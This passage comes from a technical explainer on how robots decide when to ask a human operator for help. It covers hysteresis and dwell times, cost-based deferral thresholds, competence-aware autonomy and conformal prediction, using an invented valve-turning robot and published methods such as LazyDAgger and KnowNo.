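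Hysteresis leaves the score unchanged but uses separate thresholds for switching to semi-autonomous mode and back. Suppose instead that a single threshold is set at 5%, the true risk of a turn is exactly 5%, and each reading has independent, symmetric noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Half of the readings then fall above the threshold and half below. The mode changes whenever a reading falls on the opposite side from the previous one, which happens at about half of all checks.

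Now suppose the engineers set the downgrade threshold at 7% and the return threshold at 3%, each two standard deviations from the true risk. A robot in autonomous execution switches only if a reading exceeds 7%, and a robot in semi-autonomous execution switches back only if a reading drops below 3%. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of a switch in either mode is about 2.3% per check, so the mode changes about twice in 100 checks.

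The wider gap delays some needed downgrades. At a true risk of 6%, a single threshold of 5% would have an 84% chance of triggering a downgrade at the first check. With the threshold at 7%, the chance is 16% per check, and the robot continues alone for about six checks on average. The engineers could instead leave the downgrade threshold at 5% and lower the return threshold to 1%. Downgrades would then be as prompt as with the single threshold, but operators would spend more time on the robot, because after the true risk had fallen to 2%, it would take about six checks on average to get a reading below 1%.

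Neither a filter nor a second threshold corrects a persistent error. If glare keeps the score three points too high for the whole turn, averaging the readings steadies the score but leaves it three points too high.

### LazyDAgger and later tests

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) was an early use of two thresholds in robot learning. It modifies an older training method called SafeDAgger, which trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ from a human supervisor's by more than a threshold. In SafeDAgger, the supervisor takes over when the classifier predicts a large difference and gives control back when it predicts a small one. If the classifier predicts agreement too early, the takeover can end after only an action or two.

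LazyDAgger uses the classifier only to begin a takeover. Once the supervisor is acting, the software can compare the supervisor's action with the one the robot would have taken, and it returns control when the difference falls below a second threshold. In simulated walking and running tasks, this threshold was a tenth or a half of the first. During training, LazyDAgger adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the robot experiences a wider range of situations.

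Fewer, longer takeovers save time when each switch is expensive. Hoque and colleagues express the supervisor's burden as

burden = L × C + D

where L is the time lost at each switch, C is the number of switches in both directions, and D is the time spent controlling the robot. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost 20L + 20 time units. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20.

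In three simulated tasks, with a trained program standing in for the supervisor, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. In the first task, it reduced the total burden however little time a switch took. In the other two, its takeovers lasted longer, so it reduced the burden only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions in the second task and 7.6 in the third.

In a physical test, a robot arm had to smooth, align and fold fabric, with a person available to help. In ten trials each, SafeDAgger's rule led to two successes with 53 switches, and LazyDAgger's led to eight successes with 21. But the published settings for this test put LazyDAgger's two thresholds at the same value, so the improvement can't have come from a gap between them. A likelier explanation is that LazyDAgger used the person's actual actions to decide when to return control to the robot. Both of LazyDAgger's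 failures occurred because the robot didn't ask for help when it needed to, which a better return rule could not have prevented.

LazyDAgger had mixed results in later tests. In the ThriftyDAgger experiments, Hoque and colleagues had a simulated arm thread a ring over a peg with a person available to help. LazyDAgger needed 1.7 takeovers per successful run and SafeDAgger needed 4.0, but LazyDAgger succeeded in only 11 of 20 runs, while SafeDAgger succeeded in 17. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 with 1.4 takeovers per run. A low number of switches can therefore mean that the robot is keeping control when it should hand it over.

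### Minimum dwell time and latching

A minimum dwell time keeps the robot in a mode for a set period after a switch. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) tests a version that applies only to the switch back to autonomy. Its training method, RND-DAgger, measures how unfamiliar a situation is. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first one's output on familiar data. A large prediction error suggests the situation is new. An expert takes over when the error exceeds a threshold and keeps control until the error has stayed at or below it for a set number of consecutive steps.

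On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a program as the expert, a five-step requirement reduced takeovers from 1,985 to 708. The robot's final running score hardly changed (2,490 with the requirement and 2,432 without it, well within the variation between runs). The requirement delays each return by at least five steps, and by more if the readings keep crossing the threshold.

Biré and colleagues also compared RND-DAgger with a simplified LazyDAgger. In a racing game, LazyDAgger caused 3,437 takeovers and RND-DAgger 368. On the running robot, LazyDAgger caused fewer, 312 against 708, and in a maze the numbers were about equal. They then added the minimum time to LazyDAgger's two thresholds. In the racing game, takeovers fell to 759 with no loss of performance. On the running robot, the combined conditions were so strict that the expert never gave control back. Engineers who combine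 steadying measures therefore need to check that the robot can still meet all the conditions for regaining control.

A dwell time is riskier after a switch back to autonomous execution. If the software blocked any switch for the first five seconds, the valve robot would have to continue alone even if its gripper began to slip. A gate can avoid this by applying the dwell time only to semi-autonomous execution.

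A latch is stricter and keeps the robot out of autonomous execution until someone resets it, as in the RoboAssist design. This prevents repeated switching altogether, but it delays the return to autonomous execution for as long as the person takes to respond. Combined with the one-line rule, a latch would leave the operator responsible for finishing 63% of the valve robot's sound turns. It makes more sense for rare and serious events, such as the loss of the camera image.

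### The return to autonomous execution

In SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and RND-DAgger, the software decides when to return control to the robot. Hoque and colleagues object to leaving that decision to the supervisor, who would have to guess how the robot will behave next. But in the experiment with the physical robot in Birmingham, the software took control from people in the middle of a manoeuvre. Chiou and colleagues suggest letting the operator and the software negotiate, so that the operator could refuse to hand over control at such a moment.

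For hazardous work, a rule can let the software offer a return to autonomous execution only after its own conditions are met, and let the robot resume only after the operator accepts. This takes some of the operator's attention at every return, but it prevents the software from interrupting her by taking back control.

A low score also doesn't prove that the robot is ready to return to autonomous mode, because a person's help can lower the score. If the operator is turning the handwheel herself, a progress score will look normal even if the robot couldn't finish the turn alone. LazyDAgger provides better evidence by comparing the operator's action with what the robot would have done, but this works only while a person is steering, and it covers one action at a time. Biré and colleagues add that people often choose different actions in the same situation. If two grips on a handwheel are equally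 good, the robot and the operator can disagree even though the robot is ready to continue.

ThriftyDAgger adds a limit on the robot's own risk to this comparison. Hoque and colleagues set the limit at the median risk of all the states the robot had visited under its own control, and the robot's risk must fall below that limit before it regains control. In their experiments, the downgrade threshold marked roughly the riskiest 1% of those states.

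One reason to make the return to autonomous mode harder than the downgrade is that a single clear reading doesn't cancel the evidence from an alarm. Suppose 2% of the valve robot's turns go wrong, and a detector raises an alarm in 60% of checks when something is wrong and in 1% when nothing is. After one alarm, the probability that something is wrong is 55%. If the next check is clear, the probability is still 33%. If the checks are independent, it takes four clear ones in a row to bring the probability below 5%, and it takes more if they share errors.

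The other reason is that wrongly staying autonomous can lose much more than switching unnecessarily. In the valve example, a semi-autonomous turn loses 5 units on average, 4 for the operator's time and 1 for the remaining chance of failure, so an unnecessary one wastes at most 5 units. An autonomous turn that is certain to fail loses 100 units, 95 more than bringing in the operator.

The cause of the downgrade also matters. The valve robot could return to working alone at the eighth valve because it had left the wet handwheel and the glare behind. A dirty lens or a loose gripper would have stayed with the robot, so a low score at the next valve would be weaker evidence that it could work alone, and the operator should confirm that someone has fixed the fault.

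### A complete rule

The following pseudocode combines these measures for the invented valve robot, which now checks its score ten times a second during each turn. The settings are also invented. The filter reduces independent noise to a third of its size. If the score jumps from 2% to 8%, the filtered score passes 5% after four checks, or 0.4 seconds. A single raw score above 20% or a missing score causes an immediate downgrade, without waiting for the filter, and sets the latch.

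The dwell time and the count of clear checks apply only to the return to autonomous mode, so the robot can downgrade again immediately after resuming. The operator can take control at any time. Between valves, the robot makes its usual single comparison before starting a turn, but it can't start a turn alone while the latch is set.

```
SETTINGS
  DOWN   = 5%      downgrade if the filtered score is above this
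  BACK   = 3%      count a check as clear if both scores are below this
  URGENT = 20%     downgrade at once if the raw score is above this
  ALPHA  = 0.2     weight of the newest score in the filter
  CLEAR  = 20      clear checks in a row needed for a return
  DWELL  = 10 s    shortest stay in semi-autonomous execution

AT THE START OF AN AUTONOMOUS TURN
  mode     = AUTONOMOUS
  filtered = score from the check before the turn
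  latched  = false

AT EVERY CHECK
  raw   = newest risk score
  fault = (raw is missing or out of date)

  if not fault:
      filtered = ALPHA * raw + (1 - ALPHA) * filtered

  serious = fault or (raw > URGENT)

  if mode == AUTONOMOUS:
      if serious or filtered > DOWN or operator takes control:
          enter the hold state, unless the operator is already steering
          mode        = SEMI_AUTONOMOUS
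          entered     = current time
          clear_count = 0
          latched     = serious
          notify the operator and give the reason

  else:
      if operator confirms that the cause is fixed:
          latched = false
      if serious:
          latched = true

      if not fault and raw < BACK and filtered < BACK:
          clear_count = clear_count + 1
      else:
          clear_count = 0

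      if clear_count >= CLEAR
         and current time - entered >= DWELL
         and not latched
         and operator is not in the middle of an action:
             offer to resume autonomous execution
             if operator accepts while all four conditions still hold:
                 mode = AUTONOMOUS
```

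## Setting the threshold from the costs of failure and of human help

The 5% threshold in the valve example comes from comparing the average cost of a turn in each mode. Let p be the probability that the robot fails if it turns the valve alone, and L the loss from a failed turn. Autonomous execution then costs pL. In semi-autonomous execution, the plant pays c for the operator's help and a probability q of failure remains, so the cost is c + qL. Bringing in the operator is cheaper when pL is greater than c + qL, which means when

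p > c/L + q

With the invented figures, c is 4 units, L is 100 and q is 1%, so the threshold is 0.04 + 0.01 = 5%. At the seventh valve, where p was 8%, turning the wheel alone would have cost 8 units on average, while asking for help cost 5. At a valve where p is 2%, turning the wheel alone costs 2 units on average and asking still costs 5, so the robot should carry on alone.

The threshold changes a great deal with the loss:

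| Valve | Loss from a failed turn (L) | c/L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainwater drain | 5 | 80% | 81% |
| Ordinary valve | 100 | 4% | 5% |
| Steam valve | 500 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Valve on a toxic line | 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

At the rainwater drain, taking up the operator's time is almost as bad as failing to turn the valve, so the robot should ask for help only when it is very likely to fail. On the toxic line, it should ask for help with many valves that it would close on its own elsewhere.

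As L grows, the threshold approaches q, which is 1% here. If the robot has a 0.5% chance of failing to turn a valve on its own and a 1% chance with the operator's help, calling the operator doubles the risk, no matter how serious a failure would be. To justify a lower threshold, the plant would have to make the assisted turn safer, perhaps with a better camera view or a second operator.

The threshold depends on the ratio of the cost of help to the loss, so both matter equally. If c doubled to 8 units, the threshold would be 9%, and the seventh valve would no longer trigger a request. The value of c must include the operator's time, the interruption to her other work, and the robot's idle time, including any wait for a free operator.

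### Chow's rule

The comparison goes back to Chow (1957), who treated the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem in which a designer assigns weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state the resulting principle, known as Chow's rule, for an error that costs 1 and a rejection that costs less than 0.5. The classifier should reject an input if the probability of its most likely class is no higher than 1 minus the cost of rejection. If a rejection costs 0.2, the classifier should name a class only when the probability of that class is above 80%.

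Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to a rejection, whatever happens to the input afterwards. For the valve robot, it would give a threshold of c/L, or 4%. The robot's actual threshold is one percentage point higher because the operator can also fail. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the rule for two classifiers, where the first can pass an input to the second at a cost. Passing it on is optimal when this raises the probability of a correct answer by more than that cost. In the valve notation, this is the same condition as before, p − q > c/L.

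These rules are optimal only when the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate.

### When the operator struggles with the same cases

So far q has been the same at every valve. But the glare that confuses the robot may also spoil the picture on the operator's screen. Suppose the chance of failure with her help is q = 0.01 + 0.5p. In general, if q = a + bp, the threshold becomes

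p > (c/L + a) ÷ (1 − b)

With a loss of 100 units, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. At the seventh valve, the assisted turn would now fail 5% of the time and cost 4 + 5 = 9 units, one more than letting the robot continue alone.

The same formula fits a problem in Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*. A simulated arm has failed to pick up or place an object, and it can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A wrong repair costs ten times as much as a retry, on top of the retry itself, and a question costs three times as much. A program that stands in for the person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful reply, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If p is the probability that this diagnosis is wrong, then q = 0.05 + 0.15p, and the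 threshold is

(3/10 + 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.15) ≈ 41%

Pathak and Krishna express the threshold as a probability of being right, and the robot should ask when that probability is below 0.588. If a question carries the same penalty as one retry, the threshold on the probability of failure, p, falls to 18%. If the penalty equals six retries, the threshold rises to 76%, and at ten retries the robot should never ask.

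They gave these costs to six open vision-language models, which are neural networks that take images and text as input. None adjusted its requests for help correctly as the cost of asking changed. Qwen2.5-VL asked in every episode at every cost, while Llama 3.2 asked in 19% to 29% of episodes, even when the cost was low. The models' stated confidence did not usefully predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs. The models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better, and each type of failure had only 35 or 36 test episodes.

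The robot's ability to understand an answer also affects q. When the replies described what had happened to the object instead of naming a cause from the robot's list, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%, and Cosmos3-Nano's fell from 77% to 48%. Two other models were hardly affected. Asking helps a robot less if it can't use the answer, so its threshold should be higher.

A robot can sometimes get the information it needs from its own sensors instead of asking a person. In the same simulations, a classifier could identify the cause of a slipped grasp from force readings 99% of the time, but no classifier did better than 55% from camera images. For four of the six models, reading the force data was the best choice when asking a person was weighted as equal to six or more retries. Similarly, the valve robot might give a stiff handwheel a small push and read its torque sensor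 before calling anyone.

### When help makes things worse

If q is higher than p, a downgrade adds risk. Suppose the robot would fail 2% of the time at a valve, but an operator with a delayed, blurred video feed would fail 5%. Asking her costs 4 + 5 = 9 units, compared with 2 for carrying on alone. Raising L widens the gap. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers: passing a case to an expert helps only where the expert does better than the model.

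An operator's reliability can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the optimal rule to this case by comparing the model's probability of being right with the expert's at that moment. If the valve operator's failure rate rose from 1% to 4% late at night, the threshold would rise from 5% to 8%. The robot would then work alone on more of the valves it was unsure about when the operator was least able to catch a mistake. This follows if the robot and the operator are the only choices, but a plant manager could also relieve the operator or leave the difficult valves until morning.

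A robot can also learn to predict when help will be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a network on records of 134 simulated exploration runs to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened. A third output, trained by reinforcement learning, decided whether to ask for help. Training rewarded newly explored ground and requests that led to progress, and penalised requests that did not help. To check the value of help, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with one.

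Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors while also checking the objects it had detected. Each person did one ten-minute session with the learned requests and another with a simple rule that called them when the robot stalled or stopped covering new ground.

| Per session | Simple rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by a useful intervention | 47% | 63% |
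| Area explored | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 43.8 | 39.5 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The simple rule used neither costs nor an estimate of how useful help would be, so the trial doesn't show that the learned requests would outperform a well-chosen cost threshold. The simulations included a closer comparison, a rule under which the robot asked for help whenever its predicted progress without help was below 0.2 and the predicted usefulness of help was above 0.2. With simulated helpers modelled on experts, the robot explored 219 square metres under that rule and 232 with the learned requests.

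### Measuring the costs

The formula needs values for c and L, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that these costs are usually unknown in practice. One alternative it describes is limiting the share of cases the classifier may reject. If the plant's operators could handle requests for 10% of turns, the engineers could set the threshold so that only the riskiest 10% reached them. They could also use trial runs to find a threshold that keeps the failure rate below a chosen limit.

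Some costs are easy to record. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, logged the time, joint movement and human interventions for every attempt by a small arm to move a cube into a tray and back. They propose a scheduler that subtracts a penalty for each of these from the value of a success. The penalty for an intervention corresponds to c. In an early session, failed attempts took up 56% of the arm's task time. Engineers who counted only damage would leave this lost time out of L.

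They have not yet run the scheduler on the arm, but they have compared two simpler rules. The first called a person only when the cube was out of the arm's reach, and the second also called after two failures in a row. Failures took up 27% of execution time under the first rule and 36% under the second, but the difference was not significant and there were only five sessions. The extra calls may have brought no gain because a failure did not noticeably raise p, and so gave little reason to call a person. In the logs, the next attempt after a failed attempt to place the cube succeeded 8 times out of 13, about as often as usual.

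### Competence-aware systems

A competence-aware system learns from people's reactions which autonomy level has the lowest cost in each situation, instead of using a fixed threshold. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) describe a version with four levels in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*. At the lowest level, a person performs the action. At the second, the robot must get approval before it acts. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at the highest, it acts unsupervised.

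The robot plans with three models:

- a domain model, with the possible situations and actions, the probable results of each action and its cost;
- an autonomy model, with the levels that the robot may use for each action in each situation, and the cost of using them;
- a human feedback model, with the probability that a person will approve, refuse or override an action, and the cost of that person's effort.

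The plan is the route to the goal with the lowest expected cost, and it specifies an autonomy level for every action. A refusal leaves the robot where it was, so plans that depend on actions people often refuse have a higher expected cost. After each action, the robot records the person's reaction, updates its estimates and plans again.

The robot sometimes proposes a neighbouring level, favouring levels with a low expected cost. If the autonomy model does not currently allow that level, a person must first give permission. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. In the plant, the valve robot might at first need approval to turn any wet handwheel. After the operator had approved dozens of these turns without a correction, it could ask to make them while she only watched.

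Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually choose the lowest-cost level of autonomy in every situation if it keeps returning to each one, people's reactions are consistent and eventually follow a stable pattern, and people would permit each level on the way there. They tested the method only in simulation. In one test, a delivery robot had to cross roads and go through doors on a campus. At first, a person had to approve or perform every action at these obstacles. The robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in its first run. By run 150 it no longer asked, and it performed 87.5% of actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. By then, after about 275 reactions from the simulated person, it chose the lowest-cost level in nearly all the situations it could reach on its route. When each run had a new start and destination, the robot needed about 450 runs and 375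 reactions to do nearly as well across the whole campus. In another test, a simulated car that had to pass an obstacle in its lane chose the lowest-cost level in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 reactions.

These percentages measure agreement with the person's judgement, which may be wrong. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. If an operator keeps approving a grip that slowly damages the valve stem, the robot will learn that the grip needs no approval. Once the robot works alone, it also gets no human reactions, so the feedback model can't show that the robot's performance has deteriorated. The valve formula depends instead on measured failures, which are scarce when a robot rarely fails, whereas an operator's approvals and refusals accumulate from the first day.

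### The cost of switching

The formula leaves out the cost of the switch itself, such as the time an operator needs to work out what the robot was doing. Suppose every switch in the valve example costs 1 unit, in either direction. If the robot is working alone, a downgrade for the next turn costs c + 1 + qL, so the threshold rises to 6%. If the operator is already involved, a return to autonomous execution costs 1 + pL, so it is worthwhile only if p is below 4%. The switching cost produces two thresholds, and engineers can use it to choose the gap for hysteresis instead of guessing. This calculation covers only the next turn. If the operator expects several difficult valves in a row, she can spread the cost of a switch over all of them.

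*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* works out switching costs over a longer period. Let Δ be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control instead of the person. A person who tries to take over pays a penalty h, and the attempt succeeds with probability r, the propensity to override. The attempt is worthwhile if rΔ is at least h. If the machine also requests the transfer, the transfer is certain but adds a second penalty, a. The joint transfer is better once (1 − r)Δ exceeds a. An override by the person alone is therefore the best choice only when

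h/r ≤ Δ ≤ a/(1 − r)

This range exists only if r is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 with the paper's values of 0.3 for h and 0.2 for a. This threshold applies to r, whereas risk would enter through Δ, so it can't replace the valve robot's 5% threshold. Once the person has control, returning it to the machine is worthwhile only if the machine's advantage exceeds the sum of the two penalties.

The paper tests the method on a simulated drone that descends to a set height, with one controller standing in for a human pilot and another for the autopilot. The average total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human flew throughout and 45.6 when the autopilot did. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion claims 35% and 47%. A simple gate that switched to the human whenever the error exceeded a fixed value had a cost of 55.3, worse than never switching.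 The fixed value did not come from the costs, so this result is more a warning against arbitrary thresholds than against thresholds in general. The simulated pilot's tendency to override also followed a fixed schedule that the method knew in advance, which no real operator would provide.

### Limits fixed by rule

Under all the rules so far, the robot works alone if human help becomes expensive enough, but a fixed limit can prevent this regardless of cost. In a competence-aware system, designers can bar an autonomy level for technical, legal or ethical reasons. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) formally states that the robot minimises its expected cost, but its plan may never include a barred level, even if it would cost less. Suppose the valve robot has a 1% chance of failing at the steam valve. This is below the cost threshold of 1.8% there, so the robot would turn the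 valve alone unless a rule barred unsupervised turns while anyone is in the room.

Machine-safety standards set a different kind of limit, on the reliability of safety functions. A safety function is a part of the control system that prevents injury, for example by stopping an arm when someone opens the door of its enclosure. The usual measure of its reliability is PFH_D, the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which leaves the function unable to do its job, so that the door could open and the arm keep moving. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades these functions from level a to level e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, corresponds to a PFH_D between one in ten million and one in a million.

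The 5% threshold applies to the chance that one valve turn will fail, while a PFH_D of one in a million is the chance per hour that the protection will fail dangerously. A learned risk score would have to meet the PFH_D limit if the plant relied on it to protect people. Suppose the valve robot makes 30 turns an hour, 2% of them fail, and its detector misses 40% of those failures, the share that SentryVLA missed in one simulated test. The detector would then miss 0.24 failures an hour. If each miss counted as a dangerous failure, that rate would be 240,000 times the upper limit for level d.

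A much better detector would still be hard to certify. Testing alone would require about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures occur less than once in a million hours. For a conventional safety circuit, engineers can calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of its components, the number of redundant channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. That calculation covers only random component failures. It doesn't cover a neural network that makes an error because of glare, since no component has failed, and the network may repeat the error whenever the glare returns.

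A learned score is poorly suited to be the safety function itself. Engineers can protect people with conventional measures, such as a certified limit on the robot's force or speed, and use the autonomy gate within those limits to trigger calls to an operator. If the gate fails to trigger a call, the plant may lose a valve, but people's protection doesn't depend on the score.

### The objection to pricing injuries

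If a failed turn could injure someone, L has to include the injury, which the formula then weighs against minutes of an operator's time. Many people find this wrong in principle. The plant saves the time while someone else bears the risk, and with enough valves, the small savings could add up to more than any finite value assigned to a crushed hand. L is also easy to manipulate, since a manager who wants fewer requests can lower it until the available operators can handle them.

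The usual reply is that any threshold implies a price, whether or not anyone has written it down. Rearranging the formula for a threshold t gives

L = c ÷ (t − q)

If a request for help costs 4 units (c) and the operator fails 1% of the time (q), a threshold of 5% implies that a failure costs 100 units. A manager who chooses 2% to be cautious is acting as if a failure cost 400 units, and one who chooses 1.4% as if it cost 1,000. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains the link using Chow's 1970 result that, on a graph of errors against rejections (here, requests for help), the slope at any point equals the threshold. Each further rejection therefore prevents fewer errors as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 2%, another 100 requests from the valve robot would prevent two failures by the robot and add one by the operator, so avoiding one failure would cost 400 units.

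The arithmetic is sound, but it resolves only part of the objection. A threshold's consequences can be expressed as a price, but that doesn't make the price a good reason for choosing the threshold. The manager can still use the price as a check, because a threshold that implies an absurdly low figure for an injury is too high. No price justifies a threshold at or below 1%, because at that level of risk the operator would fail at least as often as the robot.

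The plant can avoid most of the conflict by treating injuries and property damage separately. A fixed rule can forbid the robot to turn a valve, alone or with help, while anyone is within reach of the arm or the pipe. The cost formula then sets the threshold for the remaining turns, where a failure means lost product and repairs. A fixed limit still accepts some risk. A hundred robots running all year, each with a safety function that fails dangerously once per million hours, would average about 0.9 dangerous failures in total. But the limit would not rise when operators were scarce, as a threshold based on c would.

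## Setting the threshold from trial runs

The cost formula needs an accurate probability of failure, which many risk scores don't provide. Engineers can instead run the robot on sample tasks, compare the risk scores with the outcomes, and choose a threshold that keeps errors below a limit. The score can be in any units. A poor score leads to more requests for help, but it doesn't by itself push errors above the limit.

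### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence to build a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the hypothetical valve robot's model divides its confidence among four grips, and the engineers want the set to contain the right grip at least 80% of the time.

They take nine sample valves, and an operator marks the right grip at each. For every valve they calculate a score that is high when the model had little confidence in the right grip:

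score = 1 − confidence in the right grip

Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.90. With N sample cases and an allowed error rate of ε, the score that sets the threshold has the rank

(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.62. At a new valve, the robot keeps every grip that scores 0.62 or less, or equivalently, every grip with at least 38% confidence.

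The method works because the new valve's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the nine samples' scores, provided the valve comes from the same source as the samples. In eight of those places, the score is at most 0.62, so the right grip stays in the set. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

If the model's confidence in the four grips at the new valve is 85%, 9%, 4% and 2%, only the first reaches the 38% threshold, so the set contains one grip. If the confidences are 48%, 41%, 8% and 3%, the set contains two. If no grip reaches 38%, the set is empty, and the cautious response is to call the operator.

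A stricter target makes the sets larger. For 90%, the engineers would use the ninth score, 0.90, and the robot would keep every grip with a confidence of at least 10%. For 95%, the formula requires a tenth score, but the engineers have only nine. They would need at least 19 sample valves for that target.

### Robots that ask when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presented KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to narrow the robot's options to a set. The robot acts if one option remains and asks a person if several do. In simulation and on physical robots, KnowNo reached the completion rates users had chosen, with 10% to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee.

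KnowNo's guarantee holds only if a person answers faithfully whenever the robot asks. It doesn't cover errors in perception or in the movement itself. If the robot chose the right valve and then dropped the handwheel, the choice would still count as correct.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, include the robot's physical ability in the calibration. Their robot first samples ten possible movement sequences. A world model, which is a network trained to predict what the cameras will show, simulates the result of each sequence. A vision-language model describes the results in words, and another divides its confidence among the descriptions and a further option, "none of the above". Conformal prediction then gives three outcomes:

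- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, the robot asks the user a question in words.
- If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to steer the arm, and later trains on the correction.

Answering a question takes the user a few seconds, but steering the arm takes much more effort, so it is useful to know which kind of help the robot needs.

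To set the threshold for each task, Yuan and colleagues used 80 combinations of a starting scene and an instruction. Half of the instructions were ambiguous, such as a request to move a cup to "a bin" when there were two. The robot makes two or three decisions in each task, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones, so they can't count as separate samples. The researchers therefore gave each task a single score, taken from its worst decision. For a target of 85%, the threshold was the score ranked 69th, which is 81 × 0.85 rounded up.

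A later test used 20 ambiguous instructions and a real arm that had to put the cup in the right bin. An uncalibrated version of the method succeeded in 50% of the trials and carried out a wrong movement in 40%. The calibrated version succeeded in 65%, carried out a wrong movement in 10%, and correctly asked for physical help in the other 25%.

A poor confidence score still makes the sets larger than they need to be. When the model reasoned step by step before rating the options, the robot asked for clarification almost every time. Yuan and colleagues got better results by having the model first list what the user might mean and then rate the options for each meaning. Suppose a user asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sampled movements put it in the right-hand hole. A model that rates the options directly strongly favours the right-hand hole,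 but one that lists the meanings first includes the possibility that the user is left-handed, so it also gives some confidence to "none of the above".

The guarantee assumes that the world model predicts the results correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. After training on human corrections, the robot succeeded in 85% of the cup trials, but it fell slightly short of 85% in a block-insertion task and in simulation. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to the difficulty of simulating precise contact.

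### A threshold from successful runs only

KnowNo and the method of Yuan and colleagues need someone to mark the right answers. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes a failure detector whose threshold is set using only successful demonstrations. The detector tracks the gripper and the objects around it, and its score rises when their paths or relative movements differ from those in the demonstrations. It can detect a cup in the wrong place even if the arm moved normally.

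The threshold varies over the course of the task. One group of successful runs gives the average score at each moment. For each run in a second group, the researchers find the largest gap between its score and that average. They then choose an offset large enough to cover most of these gaps:

threshold at time t = average score at time t + offset

Suppose the valve robot's score averages 2 three seconds into a successful turn and 6 at seven seconds, when the wheel starts to resist. With an offset of 3, the thresholds are 5 and 9. A score of 7 would raise an alarm at three seconds but not at seven. Because the offset comes from the largest gap in each run, the false-alarm rate applies to a whole turn. If the rate were instead 1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 independent checks would be 63%.

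Rolland and colleagues call their false-alarm level approximate. They had only a few tens of runs for setting the offset, and they left out the "+ 1" in the conformal formula. With 25 runs and a target of 5%, the full formula selects the largest gap. Without the "+ 1", it selects the second largest, which a new successful run would exceed with probability 2/26, or 7.7%.

In the tests, a nominal level of 5% flagged 0.2% to 3% of steps where nothing was wrong, and a nominal level of 99% flagged only 10% to 15%. The mismatch arises partly because the nominal level applies to runs, while the measured rate applies to steps.

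Successful runs also can't show how many failures a threshold will miss. Of the two scores Rolland and colleagues tested, the simpler one worked best at nominal levels of 5% to 15%, while the other, a trained network, became competitive only at 85% to 99%. Engineers with only successful runs would not have known which level to choose.

### Testing every candidate threshold

The valve plant mainly needs to know how many turns fail when the gate and the operator are both working. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of failure rate directly in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Before each decision, their system, R2-VLA, retrieves four stored expert demonstrations and gives them to a vision-language-action model as examples. A small added network predicts how far the model's next movement will differ from an expert's. If the predicted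 difference is above the threshold, the robot asks for help and an expert supplies that movement.

The predicted difference isn't a probability of failure, so the researchers can't calculate the threshold from a failure limit. They can't find it by replaying old recordings either, since a replay can't show the effects of a different threshold. A lower threshold can even reduce the number of requests if early help keeps the robot out of trouble. Liu and colleagues therefore run the robot at every candidate threshold:

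1. They fix a list of candidates before the trials.
2. At each candidate, they run the robot on the same set of held-out tasks, with help whenever it asks, and record the failures and the ask rate.
3. They calculate how likely such a low number of failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit.
4. They certify the candidate if that probability is small enough.
5. From the certified candidates, they choose the one with the lowest ask rate.

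The third step is a binomial test. For N runs, F failures and a failure limit of ε, the probability is

P = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to F

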